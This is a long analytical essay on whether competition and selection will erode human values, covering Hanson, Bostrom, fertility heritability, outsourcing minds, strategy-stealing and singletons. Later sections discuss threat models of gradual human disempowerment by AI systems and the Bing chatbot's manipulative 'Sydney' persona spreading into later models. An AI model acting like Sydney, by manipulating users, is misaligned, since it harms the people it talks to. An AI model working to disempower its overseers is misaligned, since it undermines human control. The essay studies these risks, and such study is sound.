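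Even if Hanson is right about today's poor, they are weak evidence about our distant descendants. Poor people today have human minds, and so enjoy food, company and children. Hanson expects these descendants to have redesigned their minds, but he does not explain why they would keep those pleasures.

Caplan was optimistic for a different reason. He takes "subsistence" to mean that children have become so expensive that an average person can physically support only two. Other things could still be cheap, so people might have wonderful art, science and entertainment, and anyone who had one fewer child could afford an enormous amount of fun. He concluded that our descendants would not be forced to slave day and night; they would just care much more about children than we do. On this reading, Hanson is mainly predicting a change in values that leads to low incomes.

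Caplan added that people who want fewer children need not die out. They could put the money they save into a trust that owns land and other assets whose value rises with population. Their descendants would be increasingly outnumbered but could remain rich. A reader doubted that the majority would put up with this for long, because modern voters tend to think such wealth should be shared.

Caplan's point about cheap pleasures is good, but it may not hold forever. Watching a play takes time as well as money. If some people would rather use that time to earn enough for another child, they will leave more descendants, and a taste for plays will become rarer.

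### Bostrom's evolutionary disequilibrium

Bostrom had used the same facts five years earlier, in a section headed "Ours is an evolutionary disequilibrium". He meant that people's inherited dispositions no longer fit the conditions they live in, so people have fewer descendants than they could.

He asked what would happen if technology and social organisation stayed as they are now. People would probably evolve to want descendants for their own sake, whereas they now want sex and the company of children, or they might develop a strong instinctive dislike of birth control. Culture could produce the same result sooner if beliefs that favour large families came to dominate.

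Bostrom took the Hutterites as a sign that this had begun. They oppose all birth control and regard many children as a divine blessing, and Bostrom, citing a 1953 study, put their fertility at nine children per woman. He also cited research in which Roman Catholic women had about 20 percent more reproductive success than women of other religions, and university-educated women had 35 percent less than women with under seven years of schooling.

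Hanson used the Hutterites to predict how the present era will end, and he thought the return of adaptive behaviour would restore a "clear-headed relation between behavior and reality". Bostrom used them to warn that the conditions that have let average income rise for two centuries may not last, so nobody should assume that life in the future will resemble life now. This warning was part of his argument that competition can eliminate what people value. The Hutterites' birth rate cannot show which attitude is right.

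Bostrom was also more careful about how much the disequilibrium explains. It accounts for small families but not for dancing, joking, poetry and parties, because people did such apparently useless things long before farming, when their behaviour was presumably well adapted. This is a problem for Hanson's comparison between foragers and distant descendants. Both may behave adaptively, but what is adaptive depends on the environment. Habits that helped a forager win allies could waste the time of a mind that runs on a computer, so descendants could be as well adapted as foragers and want almost nothing that foragers wanted.

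### Whether large families will win

The fertility premise is the part of Hanson's argument that demographers can test, at least over a few generations. The United Nations forecasts population by assuming that, once a country has moved to small families, its fertility moves up and down around a fixed long-run average. Collins and Page (2018), in *The heritability of fertility makes world population stabilization unlikely*, replaced this assumption with a standard equation for a heritable trait:

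change in f per generation = h² × (θ − f)

Here f is the average number of children per woman, and θ is the average size of the families that children come from. θ is larger than f because larger families contribute more children to the average. If one woman has one child and another has three, f is 2. But three of the four children come from the family of three, so θ is 2.5. The heritability, h², is the share of the variation in family size due to genetic differences.

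Collins and Page assumed that family sizes follow a Poisson distribution, which makes θ exactly one more than f. They set h² at 0.3, in the middle of the usual estimates. Fertility then rises by 0.3 children per generation, and a country with 1.5 children per woman would return to the replacement level of about 2.1 in two generations.

With this change, their median forecast of world fertility for the end of the century was 2.21 children per woman, compared with 1.82 under the UN's method. The forecast population in 2100 was 12.4 billion instead of 11.3 billion. Forecast fertility was 2.67 instead of 1.85 in North America, and 2.46 instead of 1.83 in Europe.

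Studies of Danish twins cited by Collins and Page fit Hanson's picture of the present era fairly well. The heritability of women's fertility was close to zero before Danes began to have smaller families, and rose as high as 0.4 or 0.5 during that change. Genetic differences seem to have begun to affect fertility once people could choose how many children to have.

However, the equation cannot hold for very long, because a rise of 0.3 per generation would add ten children per woman in a thousand years. Collins and Page note that selection tends to use up the genetic variation it works on, and that cultural change could make fertility rise faster or more slowly than they forecast. In an earlier forecast, *Evolution, Fertility and the Ageing Population* (2012), Collins and Richards proposed that a recent rise in the fertility of developed countries was the start of a broad return to levels above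 replacement, but fertility then fell in most of those countries.

Arenberg and colleagues (2022), in *Intergenerational Transmission Is Not Sufficient for Positive Long-Term Population Growth*, dispute the claim that large families must come to predominate. In all but two of the 48 mostly developing countries they studied, which account for about 60 percent of the world's births, women born more recently had fewer children by the age of 30. They also divided Indian women into 16 groups by region, religion, schooling and whether they lived in a town, and found that fertility had fallen in every group. In the United States, religious women still have more children than other women, but completed family size fell by about 20 percent in both groups between women born in the 1940s and those born in the 1970s.

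Their other objection is that some children leave high-fertility groups. If women in such a group average 1.2 daughters each, and 80 percent of the daughters keep the group's ways, each woman has on average only 0.96 daughters who live as she does. In their full example, women in the rest of the population average 0.33 daughters, and a quarter of these daughters adopt the high-fertility way of life. Even with these converts, the whole population shrinks by about 1.3 percent per generation.

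A small change in the numbers reverses this. If 85 percent of the daughters stayed instead of 80, the same population would grow by about 4 percent per generation. A group with as many children as the Hutterites of 1953, who had 4.5 daughters per woman, would grow even if three-quarters of the daughters left. Arenberg and colleagues show only that growth is not guaranteed, and they accept that a group with enough children and few enough departures may yet appear.

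Hanson has since assessed both papers in Overcoming Bias' *How Long Will Population Fall?*. He doubted that selection would soon reverse the fall in fertility, since it had not done so during the long declines of ancient Greece and Rome or the past few centuries. But he admitted that it might, and said he would welcome it, although it would not fix cultural drift, his later worry about unguided value change. One of the researchers behind the 2018 forecast replied that anyone who expects a long decline has to explain how culture could keep overcoming an effect that builds up with every generation.

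One explanation is that new ways of life with few children keep appearing and attracting the children of large families. Arenberg and colleagues attribute this condition to an earlier model by Kolk and co-authors, and it resembles Dai's suggestion about ideas that compete with children for people's resources. But selection would also favour groups whose children are hard to attract, so the population would become more resistant to each new way of life.

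Hanson's argument is therefore compatible with a population that shrinks for several centuries. His premise requires only that, at some point in the future, one lineage has enough children and keeps enough of them in its way of life for a very long time. This seems likely if nobody prevents it, though data on a few generations cannot establish what will happen over thousands of years. The premise is more plausible for minds that people can copy, because a lineage of exact copies would lose fewer members to other ways of life.

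### Maladaptive and mistaken

Values can be maladaptive without resting on a factual mistake. Suppose a couple have one child and give their spare money to a hospital in another country. They know they could have raised four children and know what the hospital does with the money. Their values are maladaptive because people like them will probably leave fewer successors, but they have not got any fact wrong. A couple who spend the same money on a worthless medicine because they believe it works are mistaken, however this affects the number of their descendants.

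False beliefs can also be adaptive. Hanson's example is overconfidence, which helps people win the confidence of others. McKay and Dennett argue in *The evolution of misbelief* that some positive illusions are exceptions to the usual presumption that true beliefs are adaptive and false ones maladaptive. The same evidence therefore cannot settle both whether a belief is adaptive and whether it is true.

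In the 2009 essay, Hanson blurs this distinction by using "delusions" to cover both "wildly false beliefs and non-adaptive values that matter". The word suggests that somebody who prefers charity to a third child has misunderstood something, but Hanson shows at most that the preference will become rare. He also concedes that our delusions may lead us to do something "quite wonderful", so he cannot have thought acting on them is always bad.

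Hanson's later posts come closer to a direct argument. On Overcoming Bias, he advised readers to "make peace with Darwin" for two main reasons. First, cultures that are not adaptive disappear, so anyone who wants something they love to last should make it part of a way of life that can survive. Second, evolution, through genes and culture, produced every value that a person might use to oppose it, and it may have responded to things that the person does not understand.

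The practical reason is a good one, but it does not imply that maladaptive values are mistaken. It concerns only how people can preserve what they already love. If the charitable couple want generosity to survive for centuries, they have reason to care whether generous people have children or win converts. But the argument gives them no reason to change if they only want the hospital to treat its patients this year.

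The appeal to origins is weaker. Philosophers often use a value's evolutionary origin as a reason to doubt it. Dale and Saad (2024) call these evolutionary debunking arguments in *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*. If selection would have given people a value whether or not it was correct, their holding it is poor evidence that it is correct. Such arguments threaten adaptive values at least as much as maladaptive ones. A process also doesn't gain authority over someone's values by producing them, just as parents who taught their daughter to be honest can't order her to lie.

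Readers of Hanson's blog, Overcoming Bias, have made similar objections. Some took another post to mean that adaptation is everyone's deepest value. One replied that this was a category error, because values exist in individual brains while natural selection acts across many individuals and generations. Another reader, commenting on Hanson's statement that the cultural processes behind our shared values are "badly broken", argued that a person can criticise a value only by appealing to another value they hold. Someone who does not care whether their values spread will not see their failure to spread as a defect.

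Hanson does not seem to equate "maladaptive" with "mistaken". He describes evolution as blind in many ways and allows that people may see things it cannot. But he often writes as if being maladaptive counts seriously against a value, which requires the further premise that people want what they value to last. Many people do want this for their religion, language or family. For them, learning that a value is maladaptive is bad news about its prospects, and they could respond by changing the value or trying to change the conditions that work against it.

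## Bostrom's argument that competition can eliminate what people value

Some present values are maladaptive, and selection may make them rarer. In "The Future of Human Evolution", Bostrom considered the worse possibility that nearly everything people enjoy for its own sake will become maladaptive. Competition could then remove all of it, even as the economy grew and its participants became more intelligent and better organised.

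Bostrom argued against what he called the Panglossian view, that evolution will continue to lead somewhere good because it has done so in the past. Evolution has led from simple cells to minds and language, and human societies have since developed science, longer lives and far greater wealth. The view is named after Pangloss, the philosopher in Voltaire's *Candide* who insists that all is for the best.

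### Why past progress is weak evidence

One problem is that anyone who thinks about this question must live on a planet where evolution has already produced thinkers. Even if life died out before that stage on 99.9 percent of the planets where it began, observers on the remaining planets would find a long record of progress behind them. They would find the same record if life nearly always led to intelligence. The evolution of intelligent life on Earth is therefore not evidence for either hypothesis over the other.

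Bostrom calls this an observation selection effect. He accepts that a much closer study of evolutionary history might overcome it, but he does not attempt one. The effect does not apply equally to all progress. Observers can exist only after minds have evolved, but people in 1300 could have wondered where history was going, long before child mortality fell. The improvements of the last few centuries are therefore better evidence than the rise of intelligence, though they cover a very short time.

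Bostrom's main objection was simpler. Even if the rise of intelligent life was almost inevitable, the trend may not continue, because a process that produced minds under one set of conditions can produce something else under another. He set aside sudden catastrophes and futures in which life becomes simpler again. He asked whether life could keep growing more complex while everything of value disappeared, and described two ways this might happen.

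### The Mindless Outsourcers

The first scenario begins with uploads who make many copies of themselves. Researchers then learn to isolate the modules of a mind that do particular jobs, such as arithmetic or language, and to connect modules from different minds. Modules that follow a common standard work together more easily and so earn more, which pushes everyone to adopt it.

In Bostrom's scenario, an upload stops doing her own accounts and rents an arithmetic module when she needs one. Later she hires a language module to put her thoughts into words, and eventually an executive module to examine her goals and make the decisions about her life. Some uploads prefer to do these things themselves, like people who enjoy growing their own vegetables or knitting their own cardigans. But they get less done, and over time the uploads that outsource replace them.

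Bostrom admitted that whole minds might be the most efficient arrangement. A mathematics module might have to fit a particular language module, and both might have to fit the module in charge, so standard parts would hardly work. The economist Ronald Coase studied a similar question about companies. He argued in 1937 that firms exist because finding suppliers and agreeing on terms is expensive, so a company does some work itself that outsiders could do. Minds might keep their faculties for the same reason. Bostrom mentioned Coase's paper as relevant background but did not pursue the comparison. He argued instead that humanlike minds may be the best design only for brains made of neurons, which nobody can copy in pieces or join with fast connections. Without those limits, there might be no job that a humanlike mind does best.

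The scenario also requires that the collections of modules are not conscious. This is the weakest part of the argument, and Bostrom supported it with comparisons. A multinational company is very complex and contains many people, but hardly anyone thinks that the company feels pleasure or pain. No one thinks that a surgeon who removes a diseased piece of brain has wronged the piece. A future economy could consist entirely of things larger or smaller than a human mind, none of which can feel anything. It would be rich and technologically advanced, but no one would be there to experience it. Bostrom thought that a conscious mind on a computer matters as much as one in a brain, so he was not objecting to machines as such.

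The comparisons show that something can be complex without being conscious, but not that an efficient economy would have no conscious members. A module copied from a conscious mind might keep some experience of its own, and modules with fast enough connections might together form one large conscious mind. No theory of which systems are conscious is generally accepted, so nobody can say how likely Bostrom's outcome is, which is also a reason not to rule it out.

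### All-Work-And-No-Fun

In the second scenario, minds remain conscious but stop doing anything worthwhile. Bostrom suggested that much of the meaning in human life comes from enjoying things such as humour, love, games, art, conversation, food, friendship and parenting for their own sake. People enjoy these things because doing so helped their ancestors survive and reproduce. If that enjoyment no longer helps, selection will work against it. The fittest minds might then do dull, repetitive work without a break, to improve the eighth decimal place of some measure of output.

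Bostrom calls those who lose in both scenarios eudaemonic agents, from a Greek word for flourishing. They are conscious and still spend resources on things they value for their own sake. Ancestry is irrelevant, so a robot that enjoys music could qualify, while a copy of a human that has lost interest in everything except work would not.

Bostrom presented these scenarios as possibilities and did not claim that either was likely. He wanted to replace confidence that things will turn out well with agnosticism. To refute him, a critic would therefore have to show that both scenarios are improbable enough to ignore, not merely improbable. But knowing only that the scenarios are possible is not enough to decide how much to sacrifice to avoid them.

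### Whether art and play might survive as display

Bostrom gave three reasons to doubt the hope that future minds might go on singing and joking if they need to prove their quality. The hope rests on an idea about human evolution. People danced and joked long before the present era, so these useless-looking habits presumably have an evolutionary explanation. A common explanation is that they are hard-to-fake signals. Only a healthy peacock can maintain an enormous tail, so peahens that prefer such tails get healthy mates. Similarly, wit and musical skill are evidence of a good brain.

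Bostrom pointed out that much display in nature has to do with attracting mates, which minds that reproduce by copying do not need. This is his least persuasive reason, because people also use display to win allies and prestige. He himself quoted a writer who counted road networks and the Moon landings as displays by competing states.

Bostrom's next and more serious reason is that advanced minds could hire an auditor to inspect them directly and certify their abilities. Banks already judge borrowers by their accounts and ownership papers rather than by their watches and suits. Such a certificate would still be hard to fake, but an honest mind could obtain it with far less effort than it would need to compose a symphony. This should worry anyone who accepts Hanson's view that people signal through leisure, charity and morals, since easy inspection would make all of these signals unnecessary.

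Finally, a display may not be worth having. At potlatch ceremonies in the American Northwest, Kwakiutl chiefs competed by publicly destroying large amounts of their own wealth. Gang violence and expensive fashions can also be displays. Future minds might signal to each other in ways as beautiful as a nightingale's song, but their signals might also have no value.

### Competition as the source of human values

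A more general reply is that competition produced human values. Beren Millidge, in *When Does Competition Lead to Recognizable Values* (2026), the transcript of a talk to a workshop on life after advanced AI, starts with plankton. Many kinds of plankton coexist, although they compete fiercely for light in water that is much the same everywhere, and one might expect a single best kind to have driven out the rest. One reason is frequency-dependent selection, in which others gain by specialising against a type that becomes common, and its advantage shrinks.

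Millidge then argues that kindness and friendship spread because groups that cooperate defeat individuals who fight each other. Anger helps punish cheats. He thinks even envy is useful, because cooperation tends to break down when one member becomes much more powerful than the others. Curiosity and play are ways of exploring, which any mind that learns by trial and error has to do. Competing AIs might therefore develop values that people would recognise.

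He says this requires many agents of roughly equal power who can gain from trade, communicate, and remember who cheated them, and whose ability to calculate is limited. A rule such as "do not steal" saves agents from working out each time whether a theft would benefit them. A mind with enough computing power could do the calculation and would not need the rule. If AIs could read each other's minds, deception would be impossible, and values that exist to prevent it might also disappear. AIs might also merge instead of trading, or each pursue a single goal that leaves them little to trade.

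Bostrom had already granted that people's tastes were adaptive in the past, so most of Millidge's history is compatible with his argument. The history does refute the claim that intense competition always destroys value. But the conditions Millidge lists might well fail for minds on computers, as he says himself. Cooperation also does not require consciousness, so a peaceful society of traders could still be uninhabited in Bostrom's sense.

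### Work and pleasure in *Superintelligence*

Bostrom returned to both scenarios in chapter 11 of his 2014 book. *Superintelligence 18*, a later instalment of the reading-group guide, summarises the relevant pages. One addition is that employers might often copy an em for a single task and turn the copy off afterwards, because copying is so cheap. In a sense, this would kill a person. Ems might also live much like slaves, and employers might select ems who like living that way.

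Bostrom left open whether ems who worked all the time would be unhappy. Employers would probably choose individuals who enjoy work, and happiness might help them work harder. Ems would also be free of injury and other present causes of misery. An economy without play might therefore contain a great deal of pleasure. Readers who think only pleasure and suffering matter could accept such a world, but those who also value friendship and art for their own sake would not.

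Bostrom was less hopeful about the longer run. If minds without consciousness can earn wages more effectively, conscious minds may disappear. Outsourcing might also make individuals less distinct as more of them rent the same services.

In the discussion of the guide, Hanson objected to comparing low wages with slavery, since most people in history were poor but did not live like slaves. He said ems would suffer no hunger, cold or sickness unless they wanted to, and their surroundings would seem luxurious to us. Another participant replied that ems who enjoyed luxury would lose to ems who were indifferent to it and thought only of their jobs. Hanson answered that surroundings can be luxurious without being very distracting. He is probably right about surroundings, since a virtual palace would cost an em almost nothing. His answer is weaker for pleasures that take up working time, such as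 long conversations with friends.

### Two ways to be outcompeted

When one species outcompetes another, the loser usually dies out. Bostrom pointed out that eudaemonic agents might also survive indefinitely, perhaps without declining in number, while their share of the population and of the world's wealth kept falling.

Suppose that everyone earns a return of 3 percent a year on their wealth. Workaholic agents reinvest all of it. Eudaemonic agents spend a third of it on music, parties and friends, so their wealth grows by only 2 percent a year. At the start they own 99 percent of everything. If growth is continuous, then after t years

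workaholic wealth ÷ eudaemonic wealth = (1/99) × e^(0.01t)

where e is about 2.718. The two groups are equally rich when e^(0.01t) reaches 99, after about 460 years. The eudaemonic share has fallen to 1 percent when the ratio itself reaches 99, which takes twice as long, or about 920 years. Yet over those 920 years the wealth of the eudaemonic agents has grown nearly 100 million times. They have become poor only in comparison with the workaholics.

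Growth like this must eventually meet the physical limits that Hanson calculated. If resources allow total wealth to grow a millionfold, the two groups will reach the limit after about 607 years, when the eudaemonic agents hold about 19 percent of the wealth. If the limit is a billionfold, the groups will reach it after about 844 years, when the eudaemonic agents hold about 2 percent. After that, one group can gain only what the other loses. The eudaemonic agents could keep their share if the law protected their property and they spent no more than it earned. If not, they could lose everything and die out. Bostrom doubted that they could hold off their rivals in the long run.

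Bostrom called it a disaster even if eudaemonic agents survived with a dwindling share of the wealth, because of the lost opportunity. In the millionfold case, eudaemonic agents without rivals would have taken about 691 years to reach the limit, only 84 years longer than it took with rivals, and would then have owned all the wealth instead of a fifth of it. With rivals, most of the wealth that could have supported worthwhile lives goes to agents who do not lead such lives. This is a great loss only if it matters that good lives which could have existed never will, and people disagree about that.

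Bostrom cared about the total resources that eudaemonic agents hold, so he did not always count a shrinking share as a loss. He allowed that robots without feelings could own property and still leave everybody else better off, if they increased the total enough. The workaholics in the example do harm only to the extent that they take resources, such as land, sunlight or distant stars, that the eudaemonic agents would otherwise have reached a little later. Strict property rights would limit this harm to resources that nobody yet owned, which in a large universe would be nearly all of them.

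### Expanding first and spending later

The eudaemonic agents in the example fall behind because they spend some of their wealth while they are still growing. They could instead reinvest everything, grow at 3 percent like their rivals, and start enjoying their wealth once there were no resources left to claim. Their share would then stay at 99 percent. If this is possible, agents can care about friendship and art with almost no competitive disadvantage.

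Paul Christiano, an AI researcher, named the general idea the strategy-stealing assumption. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith explains it in *Video and transcript of talk on can goodness compete*, from July 2025. If someone who wants to create happy lives competes with a machine whose goal is to make paperclips, both need resources first, so the person can copy whatever strategy the machine uses to get them. The two behave alike until the end, when one creates happy lives and the other makes paperclips. Good values would then bring no inherent disadvantage.

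The reasoning can be applied to Hanson's model of space colonization, in which settlers who stay to enjoy their oasis fall behind the front. A probe that can build factories and launch more probes must already carry an enormous amount of information, so instructions to create worthwhile lives later would add very little. If they slowed the probe by one part in a billion, then after ten billion years at nearly the speed of light it would be about ten light-years behind a rival without them, or little more than twice the distance from the Sun to the nearest star. Accidents along the way could easily matter more. A small handicap also cannot build up forever, because the expansion of the universe is carrying most galaxies out of reach and the race must end. Colonists could race to the last reachable galaxies, then settle down and use whatever resources remained behind them.

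But the rivals may not want anything that requires saving resources. Carlsmith considers "locusts", agents that care only about growing and consuming as fast as possible. Suppose that burning a whole galaxy for fuel brings a colonist to the next one slightly sooner. Someone who wants to fill the galaxy with happy people or paperclips will not burn it, but the locusts will, so they may reach the next galaxy first.

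Carlsmith thinks that writers often confuse this case with ordinary waste. Two powers that build weapons only because they fear each other would both be better off with fewer, so they have a reason to make an agreement. Locusts have no such reason because they like the burning. How much the locusts would win depends on the physics of space travel and on whether a settled galaxy can defend itself with few resources. Carlsmith is less confident than some people he knows that defenders would have the advantage.

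Bostrom lists other ways good values might be a handicap. Decent agents may refuse to lie or steal. They may have fragile human bodies to protect, or use resources to keep their values from changing while less careful rivals use theirs to compete. The most effective strategy might itself involve suffering or tyranny, so anyone who adopted it would lose much of what they were fighting for.

Waiting might also sacrifice most of what people value in their own lives, even if it saves the distant future. If total wealth can grow a millionfold and everyone reinvests everything, growth would reach its limit in about 460 years. Until then, the patient eudaemonic agents would go without music or parties and would look just like the workaholics. Bostrom had noted that groups that expect to be outcompeted may cut back on eudaemonic activities in advance, so the losses could begin long before they actually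 lose. Patience would also spread at the expense of other values, because people who wanted to enjoy their friends now would lose ground to people who also cared about friendship but were prepared to wait centuries.

Bostrom had also doubted in 2004 that individuals in a free market could find the right balance between enjoyment and investment without help, and his reasons apply to the patient strategy too. Powerful agents might rob the others, openly or by influencing governments to pass unfair laws. The savers might also forget what they were saving for. Computers can copy values almost without error, but Bostrom noted that a mind can still change as it learns, grows or acquires new abilities.

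There is also a free-rider problem. A million people may want joyful beings to exist in the far future, but each knows that one person's savings will make hardly any difference. So they all spend their savings on something else, and the joyful beings never exist.

The patient strategy is a good reply to the claim that eudaemonic agents must lose because they want something besides growth. It works best for a few very disciplined colonists who start early and whose rivals also want to use what they capture. It weakens Bostrom's argument less in a crowded economy where agents have to earn a living every day.

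### Why a war might spare the less efficient

Bostrom raised a difficulty for his own argument in the "Detour" section of his 2004 paper. If property rights fail and agents fight over resources, one would expect the less efficient type to die out, as it would among plants or animals. Bostrom thought this need not happen, because the agents could make alliances.

Such a war would probably be fought between coalitions that each included both eudaemonic agents and their rivals. These coalitions would compete for members, and one that needed support would have reason to offer good terms to whoever could provide it. In alliances today, the strong partner may break its promises after the victory. Advanced minds might be able to prevent this by letting others scan their motives and then making their loyalty permanent. Eudaemonic agents who had joined the winning side early would then be permanently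 safe, even if they were less efficient than everyone else in it.

This seems possible, but the protection would cover only those who chose the right side, and only if permanent commitments were possible by the time war broke out. It also depends on nobody using a weapon that kills everyone, which Bostrom admitted is a large assumption. Some eudaemonic agents might have to suppress their interests to be useful allies. The war would also waste a great deal, and Bostrom thought it would be better to form a lasting global alliance without fighting first.

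### Gradual disempowerment

The blogger Scott Alexander described a possible intermediate stage between today's economy and Bostrom's uninhabited society. In *Ascended Economy?*, he imagined a company that makes batteries for electric cars. Its workers want to support their families, its chief executive wants a yacht, and a mother wants a car to take her child to football. The company replaces its inventor, workers and chief executive with software and robots. Later an automated fund buys it, and its batteries go into trucks that carry raw materials between other automated companies. Each of these changes may increase profits, but by the end the company no longer benefits anyone.

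Alexander objected that the first companies must sell to people, and later ones must sell to companies that do, so every chain of customers should lead back to a person, as should every chain of shareholders. He thought that closed loops could form only by accident, for example if a maker of mining robots and a steel producer traded with each other forever. Slight mismatches could also build up over a hundred layers of companies, until the last of them served nobody's needs. He did not expect such an economy, mainly because he thought superintelligence would arrive before it had time to develop.

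Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues give the current form of the argument in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). They think economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well at present, both because people deliberately steer them by voting, striking and choosing what to buy, and because these systems depend on people to keep them running. A state that needs its citizens for taxes, work and military service has reason to educate them and keep them reasonably content.

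In the United States, consumers account for around 70 percent of total spending, and workers have received around 60 percent of national income for more than a century. If AI does the work more cheaply, wages stop being people's main source of income, and their spending guides production less. They also lose the ability to strike. This can happen without any AI plotting against people, because each company or ministry gains by handing over one more task, just as each upload gained by renting one more module, and those that refuse fall behind.

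Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment, which correspond closely to Bostrom's two ways of being outcompeted. In relative disempowerment, people might stay rich, through investments or government payments, while AI systems controlled a growing share of the economy. They call this an enormous loss of human potential even if nobody's standard of living falls. In absolute disempowerment, the worse case, AI systems would outbid people for land, energy and raw materials until many could not afford necessities.

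They apply the same reasoning to culture. Harmful ideologies have so far needed living followers to spread them, so one that destroyed its followers tended to disappear with them. An ideology that AI systems could pass on might survive without followers. The researchers' small example of a cultural pattern that machines reproduce easily is Sydney, a moody, manipulative character that Microsoft's Bing chatbot sometimes took on in 2023. Users and journalists wrote about Sydney, their writing became training data, and later models from other companies could slip into the same character with little prompting.

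They are concerned with the loss of human influence, however, whereas Bostrom was concerned with whether the world's inhabitants are conscious and live well. In a world of happy, playful AIs where people had no say, humanity would be disempowered, but Bostrom might count the AIs as eudaemonic agents.

The outcome of competition depends largely on who owns the machines. *Superintelligence 18* says that biological humans would do quite well if they had some investments, kept most of their property and avoided a population explosion. Carlsmith similarly separates work from the values that direct it. Parents who can't fight can hire a guard to protect their children, and the guard then works for what the parents care about. In his talk, he expects that human workers will eventually be unable to compete with machines at almost anything, but machines could still compete on behalf of human values.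 He thinks the clearest version of the worry behind *Gradual Disempowerment* is that good values might put even AIs that faithfully pursue them at a competitive disadvantage.

*Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use AI systems, predicts that people will compete against teams of humans and AI assistants before they compete against AIs working alone. This would give societies more time, but competition could later remove the humans from those teams. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises the scenario of Kulveit and colleagues and a similar one, and points out that such accounts assume uninterrupted progress in AI.

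*Memetic Capture* (2026) considers culture the most dangerous case. People can notice that they have lost a job or a vote, but if culture changes what they want, they may never feel that they have lost anything. If so, elections and consumer boycotts would offer little protection. The claim is also very hard to test, because one would expect people to seem content whether or not the change had harmed them.

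Other replies question whether handing work to machines means losing control. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) offers a framework in which humanity keeps control of the things it cares about without directly controlling AI systems. According to *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), people routinely delegate decisions while keeping the ability to change the goals, the rules and who is in charge. Disempowerment would be permanent only if people lost both their influence and every realistic way of getting it back.

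That is a fair objection to any argument that infers disaster directly from dependence. Kulveit and colleagues would reply that people could also lose the means of regaining influence, because companies that profit from AI can use their wealth to shape laws and public opinion. A legal right to take back authority would protect people only while someone strong enough to enforce it had a reason to.

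## Coordination and the singleton as a way to keep values

In Bostrom's scenarios, people gain by giving up things they value, and those who refuse fall behind. Bostrom therefore proposed coordination as a remedy, and concluded that only a singleton could provide enough of it. Hanson thinks a power that large would be more dangerous than the competition it controlled.

### What counts as a singleton

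A singleton requires a single supreme decision-making agency, which could be a democratic world republic, a world dictatorship, or an uploaded person who became superintelligent and took over the world. The United Nations is not a singleton, because it can't tax people or restrain a great power that defies it. Two equally strong alliances would not count either, however firmly each governed its own members.

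Bostrom uses "agency" so broadly that a singleton need not have a ruler. If all advanced cultures came to share the same basic goals, those goals and the people who held them would form a singleton. A moral code might also become a singleton if it required its followers to favour each other. Once enough people followed the code and could check who else did, outsiders would have a selfish reason to join. But the code would have to require enough of people to coordinate the whole world's behaviour, so a universal rule against murder would probably not be enough.

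A singleton also does not have to make everyone alike. It could include people with conflicting aims, as a liberal democracy does, and a superintelligent machine might enforce a few background rules so discreetly that people hardly noticed. All singletons can solve global coordination problems, but they may use this power for any purpose. Bostrom says they could be good, bad or neutral. A dictator who cared only about output could impose a life of drudgery sooner than competition would.

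Bostrom gives several reasons to want a good singleton besides its power over selection. It could end arms races, which are expensive even when no war follows, and prevent a wasteful race into space. It could also stop the first group to get some decisive technology from taking everything. That group might become a singleton anyway, so Bostrom suggests that a singleton set up in advance could share the benefits more fairly.

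### Changing what competition rewards

One response to Bostrom's scenarios is that agents who outcompete others deserve to inherit the world. Bostrom replied that if a plague killed every mammal, the germs would have proved fitter, but nobody would call that outcome good. Another response is to leave each person free to live well. This fails because those who choose to maximise their own spread will outgrow the rest, even if they start as a small minority.

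He then considered preventing unwanted types from arising at all. Copying errors would be relatively easy to prevent. Technicians could compare each copied upload with the original several times before running it, and error-correcting codes could make mistakes extremely rare. Designers could also encrypt a self-replicating machine's control system so that any random change would almost certainly destroy the machine.

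New types can also appear without any copying error. Modules from different minds may behave unexpectedly when combined, and a person may acquire new desires by gaining a new ability or by growing up. A society could prevent all such changes only by banning enhancement, experimentation and reorganisation, and Bostrom thought such a static world undesirable in itself.

Prevention would also come too late. Bostrom assumed that some people alive today would, if uploaded, make many copies of themselves and gladly give up leisure to spread faster. Prevention would require removing them from the population, and he saw no practical and ethical way to do that. He thought prevention useful only in particular cases, such as laws against building powerful AI with goals hostile to human values.

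The remaining option is to change the fitness function, the rule that determines which types spread in a given environment. Laws, institutions and other people's attitudes are already part of that rule. Bostrom rejected the complaint that changing the function supports the weak, because how a society is organised partly determines who is weak.

Bostrom wanted the policy to restrain only agents that would reduce the total resources of eudaemonic ones. It need not favour eudaemonic agents everywhere, because harmless agents of other kinds could be useful to them, as many other species are to humans.

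A ban on outsourcing would be simple but inefficient, because Bostrom's scenario assumes that outsourcing is the most efficient way to do many jobs. He preferred to tax outsourcing and subsidise eudaemonic minds, so that people would outsource work only where doing so brought the largest gains.

The workaholics and eudaemonic agents of the earlier example show how such a tax might work. Both earn 3 percent a year, but the eudaemonic agents spend a third of it, so they grow at only 2 percent. If each group owns half of all wealth and the government transfers a sixth of the workaholics' returns to the eudaemonic agents, the workaholics grow at 2.5 percent. The eudaemonic agents receive 3.5 percent, still spend 1 percent and also grow at 2.5 percent, so their share of wealth stops falling.

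### Why a free market would not be enough

Economists might doubt that eudaemonic minds need a subsidy. Governments don't usually tax investment to make people enjoy themselves, because people can decide how much to spend and how much to save. If they value music and friendship, they will presumably devote resources to them. Bostrom gave three reasons why this freedom to choose might not protect eudaemonic agents in the long run.

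The first is theft, which also threatens agents who save now to enjoy their wealth later. Each side could rob the other, but Bostrom expected the less productive eudaemonic agents to lose more than they stole.

The second is that eudaemonic agents may change their preferences, or have offspring who do not share them. Their numbers would hold up only if at least as many agents changed in the opposite direction. Suppose agents of both types have equally many successors, but in each generation 1 percent of the eudaemonic agents' successors become workaholics, while only 0.1 percent of the workaholics' successors become eudaemonic. These changes alone would eventually bring the eudaemonic share to about 9 percent.

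The third is the free-rider problem. People might all prefer a world where everybody contributed to what Bostrom called a "eudaemonics conservation fund", yet each would rather let others pay.

These reasons support some collective action, but not all of them require a world power. A state could protect property and collect contributions within its borders. Bostrom needed another argument to show that no state could do this for long while it had rivals.

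### Why Bostrom thought only a singleton could do it

He argues that selection among individuals would reappear as selection among powers. Suppose one country adopts the tax in the example and grows at 2.5 percent a year, while an equally rich neighbour contains only workaholics and grows at 3 percent. After about 460 years, the neighbour will be ten times as rich. Its economy will have doubled about 20 times by then, so if uploads let it double every month, the same gap would open in about 20 months. The taxing country would then have to give up the tax or accept a shrinking place in the world.

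A singleton has no outside competitors, so its slower growth doesn't put it at a competitive disadvantage. But Bostrom thought it would have to prevent any group inside it from growing strong enough to overthrow its laws. It could do this with separate tax codes for eudaemonic and other agents, and perhaps a ban on creating the most dangerous types of agent.

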